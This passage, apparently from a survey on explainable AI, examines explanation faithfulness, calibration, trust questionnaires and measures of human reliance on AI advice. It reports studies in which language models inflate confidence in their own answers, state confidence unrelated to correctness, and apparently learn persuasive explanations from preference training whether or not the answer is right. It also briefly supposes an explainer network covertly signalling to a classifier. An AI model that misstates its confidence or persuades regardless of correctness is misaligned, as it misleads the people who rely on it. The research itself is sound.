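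Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against accepting claims of faithfulness by construction without question. In the film-review system, the network that selects the words processes the whole review, so in principle it could select words that signal its own classification to the second network, the classifier. The words shown would still be the ones the classifier used, but they would not fully explain the system's decision.

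An explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the marked words more convincing, so they accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, even though the marks have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The case is extreme, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any correlation between an explanation's plausibility and the model's correctness will help users in the same way.

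Users compare the rationale they see with their own thinking, so a plausible explanation is enough to raise their confidence, whether or not it is faithful. This is a serious problem for confidence as a criterion. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation given with it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge would act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

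### When the network is right for reasons no expert uses

Even when the explanation is faithful, the definition of confidence gives odd results if the user has no reasons of her own to compare. Ophthalmologists do not know how to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network to do it with 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The network was right 86.5% of the time on later UK Biobank photographs.

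The network's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.93. This is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen photograph of a man's eye a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen photograph of a woman's eye, so guessing would give 0.5. An earlier network by Poplin and colleagues had reached 0.97, which surprised ophthalmologists.

Performance was lower in ordinary clinics. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.80 for photographs from a mixed population of patients. Korot and colleagues tested their network on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and its accuracy fell to 78.6%, which is still far better than an ophthalmologist can do unaided.

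An ophthalmologist who used agreement as her criterion would have little reason for confidence in this network, although it is much better at the task than she is. The heatmaps do not help much, because they mark the optic nerve and the main blood vessels, which she knows well, but don't show how these differ between men and women.

She can still find out where the network fails. At Moorfields, it was right for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea (the small central area responsible for sharp vision) and 69.4% of eyes with a diseased one. This comparison is a useful answer to Ras and colleagues' question about when a network works, and making it didn't require anyone to reason as the network does.

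Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to turn such a network's reasons into ones that doctors could use. They trained their own network only on photographs of healthy eyes, so that it could not exploit diseases that are more common in one sex. They then used heatmaps and other visualisations of the network to form 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ. Tests on 100 new photographs found significant differences for nine of the hypotheses. Five of the nine were still significant in another 400 photographs, after a correction for the number of tests. In men, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic nerve was also darker.

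Finally, they taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists performed at chance, no better than 31 people without medical expertise. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists' scores rose by more than two and a half standard deviations.

An ophthalmologist who has had this training may find that the same heatmaps make sense, so her confidence in the network could grow. But it is unclear how far her new reasons match the network's. Delavari and colleagues confirmed that the features differ between men's and women's eyes, which doesn't establish that the network relies on those features.

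An unfamiliar reason may still be a bad one. The network might have found a real biological difference, or it might depend on a spurious cue such as the type of camera. But familiar reasons can be wrong too. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments about medical AI, describes the history of radical mastectomy. Surgeons long preferred this operation because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were mistaken. They would have had confidence in a network that relied on the same reasoning. When a network's reasons differ from its user's, it seems better to investigate the difference, with new data if possible, than to count it against the network.

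### When the heatmap looks right and the answer is wrong

A heatmap can also match the region the user would mark even though the network's prediction is wrong. Suppose an X-ray shows a cloudy patch in the lower left lung, caused by a tumour. The network outputs 0.9 for pneumonia, and its heatmap covers the patch almost exactly as the radiologist would have marked it, so the IoU is close to 1. The heatmap may even be faithful, if the network relied on the patch but associated it with the wrong disease.

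If user confidence simply follows agreement, it rises in this case. Plausibility does not prevent this, since *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as being convincing whether or not the model was correct. The paper treats explainers as having an incentive to pursue plausibility, and concludes that pursuing it in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

Ras and colleagues' requirement that users see the network's errors partly solves this problem. If the radiologist sees the tumour case during training, along with the true diagnosis, she learns that a sensible heatmap can accompany a wrong answer. On the ward, she may not get the true diagnosis for weeks.

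Researchers could check in advance how useful agreement is to her by comparing the average overlap for right answers with the average for wrong ones. If both averages are 0.5, the match between the heatmap and her own view doesn't help her judge whether a particular answer is right. If the average is 0.6 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, a poor match is a useful warning. As with the random punctuation, this warning could be useful even if the heatmaps were unfaithful. Benchmarks usually report a single average over all answers, which cannot distinguish these two cases.

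### Calibration

A user who wants to know how likely an answer is to be right might do better to look at the model's confidence. This only works if the network is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, and likewise at other levels.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, with similar confidence. In each bin they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, ignoring the sign. They then average these differences, giving larger bins more weight:

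ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

N is the total number of answers, and nₘ is the number in bin m. Suppose the pneumonia network gives 100 answers. It gives 60 with a confidence of 0.9, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 26 (65%) are right. The differences between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The network in this example is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. The ECE does not show this because it ignores the direction of each error. The bins are still useful because the two errors partly cancel out without them. Across all 100 answers, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74, a difference of only 0.04.

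A well-calibrated network's confidence can also be useless for individual cases. If a network is right 74% of the time and attaches 0.74 to every answer, its ECE is zero, but the radiologist cannot tell which answers to check. She needs confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The AUC can measure this too, here as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the example with 100 answers, it is about 0.59, counting ties as half, which is not much better than guessing.

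Neither measure takes the network's reasons into account. A network that relies on the ward's marker could be well calibrated in the hospital that uses it. Calibration and user confidence can therefore vary independently.

### What readers infer from a language model's explanations

People who use a language model usually see its text but not its probabilities, so they have to guess from the wording how sure to be of an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). For GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, they chose 350 multiple-choice questions per model and used the probability the model gave to its chosen option as its confidence. For GPT-4o, they used 336 trivia questions, asked the model whether its own answer was true, and took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

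The study had 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States. For each of 40 questions, they saw the model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Nobody asked them whether the model reasoned as they would, so their estimates are neither model confidence nor user confidence in the survey's sense.

In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations. The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants' estimates had AUCs between 0.59 and 0.60. The participants were also worse calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated how often the models were right.

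Part of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover high and low model confidence about evenly, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its questions and PaLM2 on 50%. Participants who expected the models to do as well as they do on everyday questions would have overestimated their accuracy. The choice of questions would not explain why participants found it so hard to tell right answers from wrong ones.

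In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers that came with a statement of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants responded strongly to the wording, as one would hope, but they also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, compared with 24 to 34 for the short ones, and they did not help participants spot errors. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, with moderate statistical evidence of no difference between the two.

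Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the participants read superficially and took length as a sign of quality. They also hypothesize that such convincing explanations come from training. Developers train language models partly on people's choices between responses, and if people prefer long, detailed explanations, the models will learn to write them whether or not the answer is right.

Most participants had little knowledge of their own to compare with the explanation. In the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The survey's definition of confidence assumes a user with her own line of thought, such as a radiologist, which these participants mostly lacked. Those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were not clearly better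 at judging the model, but a layperson's self-rating is a poor substitute for medical training, so this result may not apply to experts.

The gap narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses in which a participant had happened to see "not sure" when the model's probability was low, "sure" when it was high, and so on. In that subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, however, since they could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know a better one.

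This remedy requires a model whose confidence is informative about its accuracy, and studies of newer models give reasons to doubt that it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that the confidence of commercially available models exceeds their accuracy on average. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were worse calibrated on answers presented as their own than on answers presented as the user's. They gave inflated scores to the answers presented as their own, which is the opposite of what flattery of the user would produce.

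The least encouraging result is about the confidence models state, in words or numbers, when asked. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the task in its title. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence also differed reliably between models, so a high number mainly indicated which model had produced it. This was a case study of one unusual task, and stated confidence may well be more informative on others.

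## Trust: what it is and how it is measured

As Ras and colleagues define trust, users begin to trust a network when they no longer need to check its answers, after satisfactory testing and enough good experience with it. A radiologist can have confidence in the pneumonia network and still check every answer it gives. If the network consistently performs badly in practice, users may "un-trust" it, which means that they should not use it.

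### Test accuracy as a measure of trust

Test accuracy alone doesn't show whether a network can be trusted, although Ras and colleagues call it a direct measure of trust and add that lower accuracy reduces trust proportionally. Whether a decision needs checking is a yes-or-no question, and the answer depends on how serious the mistakes would be. Someone sorting holiday photographs could leave a 98% accurate network unsupervised, but a hospital might not accept two wrong diagnoses in every hundred, particularly if both are missed cases of pneumonia. The meaning of an accuracy figure also depends on how common the disease is. If 5 patients in 100 have pneumonia, a network that always answers "no pneumonia" is 95% accurate but misses every case, so it shouldn't be trusted with a diagnosis.

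Their own caveats about unrepresentative test data and changing conditions weaken the claim further. If the test X-rays come from the same hospital as the training X-rays, the ward's marker raises accuracy on both. Accuracy falls when the ward stops using the marker, and the test results don't reveal this problem beforehand. A high probability for a single answer doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct either, since researchers can make a network give confident wrong answers by slightly altering its inputs.

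Trust can also reasonably change while accuracy stays the same. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) imagine a network that is no more accurate than a coin toss. An explanation then reveals that it does much better on some kinds of cases than on others. For instance, it might be right about 45 of 50 adults but only 5 of 50 children. Its accuracy is still 50%, but a radiologist who knows this can use it for adults. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate right answers from wrong ones, and is not really trust in the model's general performance.

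### Trust as an attitude

Researchers who study how people use machines usually treat trust as a state of the person. In a 2004 paper on automation that Ras and colleagues cite, John Lee and Katrina See describe it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, describe how this attitude leads to action. A person forms the attitude from information about a model and earlier experience with it. The attitude produces an intention to rely on the model or not, and the intention leads to the behaviour, reliance.

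Jacovi, Miller and colleagues treat risk as a precondition of trust. A loan officer can trust a credit-scoring system only if a wrong score would hurt her, for instance because the borrower defaults, and she knows that the score could be wrong. They also distinguish distrust, which is the belief that a system may act against one's interests, from a lack of trust, where a person may have no belief about the system at all.

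In their account, all trust in AI is trust that a system will keep to a contract, meaning behaviour that its developers have promised or users can fairly expect. They want researchers to specify which contract they mean. Correct diagnosis is one, and the European Union's requirements for trustworthy AI suggest others, such as protecting privacy and avoiding unfair bias. A radiologist might trust the network to diagnose adults correctly but not to keep their data private, so "Do you trust this system?" may have no single answer.

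Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) uses this definition and notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Suppose a radiologist trusts an excellent network because she liked the company's brochure. Her trust is appropriate but not warranted, because she would trust a bad network with the same brochure just as much. Researchers can therefore test whether trust is warranted by changing how well the network works and checking whether trust changes too.

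Jacovi, Miller and colleagues distinguish two causes of warranted trust: the system's observable reasoning, which produces intrinsic trust, and its behaviour, which produces extrinsic trust. Testing and experience, the two routes to trust in the 2020 survey, are mainly extrinsic and can work without any explanation. A heatmap matters mostly for intrinsic trust, and only if it is faithful. If it shows reasons that the network never used, a radiologist who approves of them is not responding to the network's reasoning.

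### When trust, trustworthiness and reliance come apart

Suppose the pneumonia network has been right for 97% of patients at one hospital for two years, with no marker to help it, and has found nearly everyone who had the disease. It is trustworthy for this job. A radiologist there has not trusted it since she saw it miss an obvious case. But on winter nights she has 80 X-rays to read, so she relies on it heavily, looking only at the X-rays it flags and accepting its other answers.

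A questionnaire would record the radiologist's low trust in the network, and the hospital's logs would record her high reliance on it. Showing that the network is trustworthy would require comparing its results with the patients' final diagnoses. Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can also change independently. A second radiologist on the shift would reduce her reliance without changing her opinion of the network. A new X-ray machine could make the network less trustworthy long before anyone's trust or reliance changed.

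### Trust questionnaires

Attitudes such as trust are hard to observe, so researchers usually ask people about them. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Brühlmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most common questionnaire in studies of AI is one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. In questionnaires of this type, people rate how far they agree with statements of trust and distrust. For their experiment in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) adapted a German version with seven answer options. Its items include "This explanation is reliable" and "This explanation is misleading". These items concern the explanation rather than the network, and a person could find an explanation reliable precisely because it exposed an unreliable network.

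Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, developed scales specifically for explainable systems. Their trust scale, reprinted in *Features of Explainability* (2022), has eight items, including "The outputs of the app are very predictable" and "I am wary of the app". People answer from 5 (agree strongly) to 1 (disagree strongly). Suppose a radiologist answers 4, 3, 2, 4, 5, 4, 4 and 3. Her sixth answer means she is somewhat wary of the app, which counts against trust, so the researcher reverses it to 6 − 4 = 2. Her trust score is the average of the eight numbers, 27 / 8, or about 3.4.

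Papers usually report a reliability coefficient with such scores, most often Cronbach's alpha. It measures how far the answers to different items rise and fall together across people. In its standardised form, with k items and an average correlation of r between them:

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Eight items with an average correlation of 0.28 give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.76. Thirty items with the same average correlation give 0.92, even though the individual items are no better. A high alpha means that the quirks of individual items have little effect on the total. It doesn't show that the items measure trust, since questions about how attractive the screen looks could have an equally high alpha.

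Some items in the Hoffman trust scale are questionable. One is about whether the system works quickly, which has little to do with trust. Another is the statement that the user can count on the system "to be correct all the time". A radiologist who knows that the network is wrong about 3% of patients should disagree, so her accurate knowledge lowers her trust score. A more useful item, from a separate scale for satisfaction with explanations, is about whether the explanation lets her judge when to trust the system and when not to. However, it only records whether she thinks she can judge.

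Scharowski, Brühlmann and colleagues tested the Jian questionnaire in a preregistered experiment, with the plan published in advance. Their 1,485 participants watched and rated interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The original questionnaire treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. The answers did not support this and pointed to two separate factors, which fits Jacovi, Miller and colleagues' view that distrust is more than a lack of trust. In Newen and colleagues' data, trust and distrust correlated at −0.6, so they shared only about a third of their variation. A single average may therefore give a radiologist who finds the network both impressive and dangerous the same middling score as one who has no opinion.

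### Whether explanations raise reported trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), which Atf and Lewis call moderate. The square of this correlation is 0.038, so explainability is associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust. In an experiment with two groups of equal size, this would be a difference in average trust of about 0.4 standard deviations.

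The narrow interval describes the average correlation, not the spread of correlations across studies. It comes from a model that lets the true correlation vary between studies, and it is about twice as wide as the interval from a model that assumes one true correlation (0.194 to 0.214). This suggests that the true correlation does vary. If the studies were all about the same size, the two intervals would imply true correlations mostly between 0 and 0.4.

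A correlation does not show that explanations cause trust either, since people who like a system may rate both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly. Atf and Lewis also describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that showed them their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of how the tool worked, but they trusted it largely because researchers, rather than a company, had made it.

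Experiments can directly test what influences trust. In an early one, reported in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), people judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, then saw the same tweets with a classifier's verdicts. Depending on the group, the classifier was right about 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and it highlighted the four words that most influenced each verdict, four random words, or none. To check the highlights, the researchers ran the classifiers on only the four words. The classifiers gave their original verdict at least 97% of the time with the influential words and about three-quarters of the time with the random words.

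After using one of the nine combinations, participants filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire. The 286 usable responses gave these averages, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.5:

| Classifier's accuracy | No highlights | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Classifier accuracy affected trust the most. Without highlights, trust in the best and worst classifiers differed by about two standard deviations. Highlights never raised average trust, and even faithful ones lowered it for the best classifier by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, perhaps because they conflicted with participants' own ideas of what makes a tweet offensive.

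The worst classifier always gave the opposite verdict to the best, so it was just as predictable, and a user could have been right 97% of the time by reversing its verdicts. Participants still rated it as much less predictable (1.8 to 2.1, against 2.9 to 3.2). The predictability item apparently measured how often they agreed with the classifier. Participants could also judge the tweets themselves and so spot mistakes at once, which a doctor with an unclear X-ray cannot do.

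Participants' behaviour did not match their trust ratings. With the best classifier, people who saw the influential words highlighted changed a correct answer to match the classifier's wrong one 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who saw no highlights, even though the group without highlights reported more trust. These percentages are rough because each person had only one opportunity to make this change.

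Newen and colleagues tested a more elaborate explanation and found no increase in trust either. They asked 196 people to imagine choosing a network that reads handwritten digits for their company. All saw accuracy figures, and 100 also saw a picture of where the network was uncertain. The two groups' trust scores differed by 0.065 standard deviations, though with a sample this size the true effect could be as large as about 0.35. Distrust was slightly higher among people who saw the picture (0.26 standard deviations). Newen and colleagues call this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.070 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

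*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports a much larger effect. Average trust in a loan-approval system was 2.98 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. But the study had only 15 participants across four conditions, so the result is weak evidence.

### Whether lay users separate trust from accuracy

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, ran a preregistered study with 418 people from a panel designed to represent the UK population. Each person saw 15 images of skin lesions, each shown with a network's melanoma score, a second score for how reliable the prediction was, and a heatmap. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was.

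The three ratings were almost interchangeable. Trust and trustworthiness correlated at 0.93, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy at 0.91, and trust and estimated accuracy at 0.87. Some overlap is expected because people should trust predictions they think are accurate, and people who set three similar sliders 15 times may start to set them alike. But a correlation of 0.93 suggests that participants barely distinguished trust from trustworthiness, and Ventura and colleagues merged these two ratings for the rest of their analysis. Doctors might distinguish the two better than lay people who had no guidance on what the words meant.

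Every participant saw explanations, so the study does not show whether explanations affect trust. The introduction differed between groups. One group saw no example predictions, and three others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. A fifth group also learned that slightly blurring or rotating an image could change the prediction a lot. Only this warning reliably affected how closely participants' ratings of individual cases matched the network's performance, and not in every analysis. It had no clear effect on a 30-item trust questionnaire that participants completed at the end. Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that participants' judgements became more accurate over the 15 cases.

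They conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. Which set of 15 cases a participant saw explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings and about 31% of the variation in the distance between those ratings and the network's performance. The larger figure is hard to interpret because the network performed better on some sets than on others, so the distance would have varied between sets even if every participant had rated every case at 70.

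A wrong prediction could not do the participants real harm in any of these experiments. The skin-lesion study paid a £1.50 bonus for the best estimates of accuracy, and Newen and colleagues' participants chose a network for an imaginary company. If trust requires a real risk, as Jacovi, Miller and colleagues argue, such ratings may show how much people expect they would trust a system, and that expectation could change once they had a real patient to consider.

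### Trust and reliance in studies of healthcare

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people used AI systems with explanations, and reports that 30 measured trust and only two measured reliance.

Part of this gap comes from the review's definition of reliance as a user's willingness to hand control to the machine. Six studies measured how much users changed their own predictions after seeing an explanation. Two of these called the change reliance, but the review counts it as the explanation's power to persuade. Twenty-three studies, including three of those six, measured how well people performed with the system. Researchers therefore looked at behaviour more often than a reader would infer from the two studies counted under reliance. But neither of those two observed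 anyone handing over control. One asked users to rate their willingness, and in the other, users said they should not rely on the system completely.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues offer two explanations: most studies test a prototype once, while reliance develops with repeated use, and it is still unclear who is responsible when a doctor follows an AI recommendation. They also found that most studies used questions written for that study and almost none reused another study's, which makes the trust scores hard to compare. About half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer.

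### Whether more trust is better

Löfström and colleagues point out that complete trust is appropriate only for a system that is always right, and that an explanation could raise trust while making it less appropriate. Suppose the pneumonia network is right about 80 of 100 patients. Without explanations, a radiologist accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. With fluent written explanations, she accepts all 100, so her trust has gone up but she no longer catches any mistakes.

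Atf and Lewis draw on a related distinction between trust enforcement, which presents selected information to make people trust a system, and trust empowerment, which gives them all the relevant information and lets them decide. Unlike enforcement, empowerment can also succeed when trust falls, if people learn that they had trusted the system too much. A study that counts only increases in trust would record this as a failure.

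Too little trust also does harm. Ventura and colleagues note that in healthcare, dismissing a model's useful advice can have serious consequences, as can treating the model as an authority. If a good network would catch ten cases of pneumonia a year that the doctors miss, a hospital that doesn't use it will miss those cases. An explanation that persuaded the doctors to use it would help patients, even if it taught them little about how the network works. Rising trust is therefore not always suspicious, but this argument applies only to networks that deserve more trust than they get. Someone has to measure a network's performance first to find out whether it does, because a trust score cannot show this.

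A more informative experiment tests whether people who see explanations of a better and a worse network trust the better one more. Newen and colleagues did this with the 100 participants who saw pictures. The two networks had the same accuracy figures, but one marked badly written digits as uncertain, while the other did the opposite. Participants trusted the first network more, by about half a standard deviation. Although the pictures had not raised trust on average, they helped people tell the networks apart.

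How people told the networks apart is less reassuring. Of the 85 who answered a question about this, 36 relied on the number of uncertain points and 29 on whether the labels on individual digits made sense. The first network also had far fewer uncertain points, so the larger group might have preferred any network that simply understated its uncertainty.

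## Whether explanations help users accept right advice and reject wrong advice

A radiologist usually works with one network and has to decide for each patient whether to follow it. Her trust in the network only roughly predicts what she will do. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed them. Researchers therefore have to observe people's decisions to find out whether explanations improve them.

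### Answering before and after the advice

Many experiments count how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this count includes cases where the advice changed nothing. If a radiologist and the network both diagnose pneumonia, nobody can tell whether she relied on the network or would have given the same answer alone.

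They therefore use a procedure from research on human advisers. The user answers, sees the advice, and then answers again. Only cases where her first answer and the advice disagree count towards two ratios:

relative AI reliance = own errors corrected after right advice / all own errors followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = own right answers kept after wrong advice / all own right answers followed by wrong advice

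Both scores run from 0 to 1. A user under-relies on the AI when she keeps a wrong answer despite right advice, and over-relies when she gives up a right answer for wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues treat a score of 1 on both as a theoretical ideal, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could spot.

Suppose the radiologist reads 100 X-rays, and keeps her answer whenever the network agrees with it:

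| First answers | X-rays | Correct at the end, no explanations | Correct at the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the network right | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| Only the radiologist right | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 76 |

Explanations raise the user's relative AI reliance from 18/30 = 0.6 to 24/30 = 0.8 and lower her relative self-reliance from 4/10 = 0.4 to 2/10 = 0.2. Her accuracy rises by four points, but she resists wrong advice half as often.

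The explanations have not made her better at telling right advice from wrong. Without them, when she and the network disagree, she switches to its answer 60% of the time, both when it is right (18 of 30) and when it is wrong (6 of 10). With them, she switches 80% of the time in both cases. Her total rises only because the network is right in three-quarters of their disagreements. If there were 30 X-rays that only she got right and 10 that only the network got right, the same change in behaviour would lower her total from 68 to 64.

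The network alone scores 80, so the hospital would do better still without her. According to Schemmer and colleagues, people improve on the AI when they resist wrong advice in more cases than they refuse right advice. With explanations, she resists wrong advice in 2 cases and refuses right advice in 6, which gives 80 + 2 − 6 = 76. If she still refused right advice in 6 cases, she would have to resist wrong advice in at least 7 of the 10 cases where only she was right. Researchers use the term complementary performance for a person and an AI doing better together than either does alone.

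### What the ratios leave out

Asking users for a first answer changes the task. A radiologist who opens an X-ray with the heatmap already on it, for example, never forms an independent first answer. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have given a first answer may stick to it, which would make overreliance look rarer than it is in normal use.

The ratios also score each decision by its outcome, which Fok and Weld (2023) consider a mistake in *In Search of Verifiability*. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the AI, she has acted sensibly, even in the rare case that it is wrong. They propose to call reliance appropriate when the user follows either her own judgment or the AI's, whichever she should expect to do better given what she knows. By this standard, a radiologist who cannot tell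 which of the network's answers are wrong should accept all of them. She would then score 80 in the example, with a relative self-reliance of zero.

People who accept an AI's right advice and reject its wrong advice can still make poor decisions. Fok and Weld describe two people who classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let them tell when it is right. Both rely on the AI equally well, but the one who is 80% accurate alone has an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with it, while the one who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%.

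Researchers have not settled on terms for how users respond to AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, compares three ways of classifying the same behaviour. When a user corrects her own error after receiving right advice, this is "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. The review also finds little research on whether the measures are valid across fields.

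### Experiments before 2025

One of the early experiments compared explanations with a simpler aid, the model's confidence. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases with feedback, the workers made 40 predictions, choosing each time between their own answer and the model's. Some saw the model's confidence, given as how often it was right on similar people ("N times out of 10"). The cases covered the range of model confidence evenly, so the model was right on only 75% of them. The workers were right on 65%.

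Workers who saw the model's confidence scores switched to its answer more often when its confidence was high, especially above 80%. Those who did not see the scores switched about equally often at every confidence level. Yet the scores did not make final decisions more accurate. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, and the workers were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, so rejecting its low-confidence answers did not improve their accuracy.

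In a second experiment, a bar chart showed how much each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. Zhang and colleagues hoped that in uncertain cases no bar would stand out and users would take this as a warning. But people who saw the charts switched about as often at low confidence as at high, as did those who saw nothing extra. Only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

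Other experiments of the time seemed more favourable, because people decided better with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at those results again and noticed that the AI would have done better still without the people. Some of their figures:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
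| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat content of meals (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who estimated house prices with a model's help were about $99,000 closer to the true price than people working alone, but $32,000 further away than the model. When an AI is this much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand it.

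Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks, with around 100 completing each version. In two of the tasks, one on beer reviews and one on book reviews, participants judged whether each review was positive, and the AI was right 84% of the time. The third task used logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools, and the AI was right 65% of the time. Participants earned a bonus if they did better than they would have by copying the AI. All the assisted groups saw the AI's confidence, and some also saw explanations. These were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

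People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on every task, but explanations did not raise accuracy further. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time unassisted, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that most supported its answer. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

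On the book reviews, by contrast, people who saw this kind of explanation did about 5% better when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence did. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's errors on these reviews obvious and learned to be wary of it.

As a remedy, they also tried having the system explain only the chosen answer when the AI was confident and add the case for the alternative when it was not. People then agreed with the AI less often on doubtful cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Replacing the automatic highlights with passages chosen by one of the researchers did not help either, although participants liked these passages. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

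Wrong advice was probably unusually persuasive on the logic questions. The researchers took explanations of the right answers from a preparation book, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length, so participants could not tell them apart by style. This is a harsh test, but a reasonable one for systems that write equally fluent arguments for right and wrong answers.

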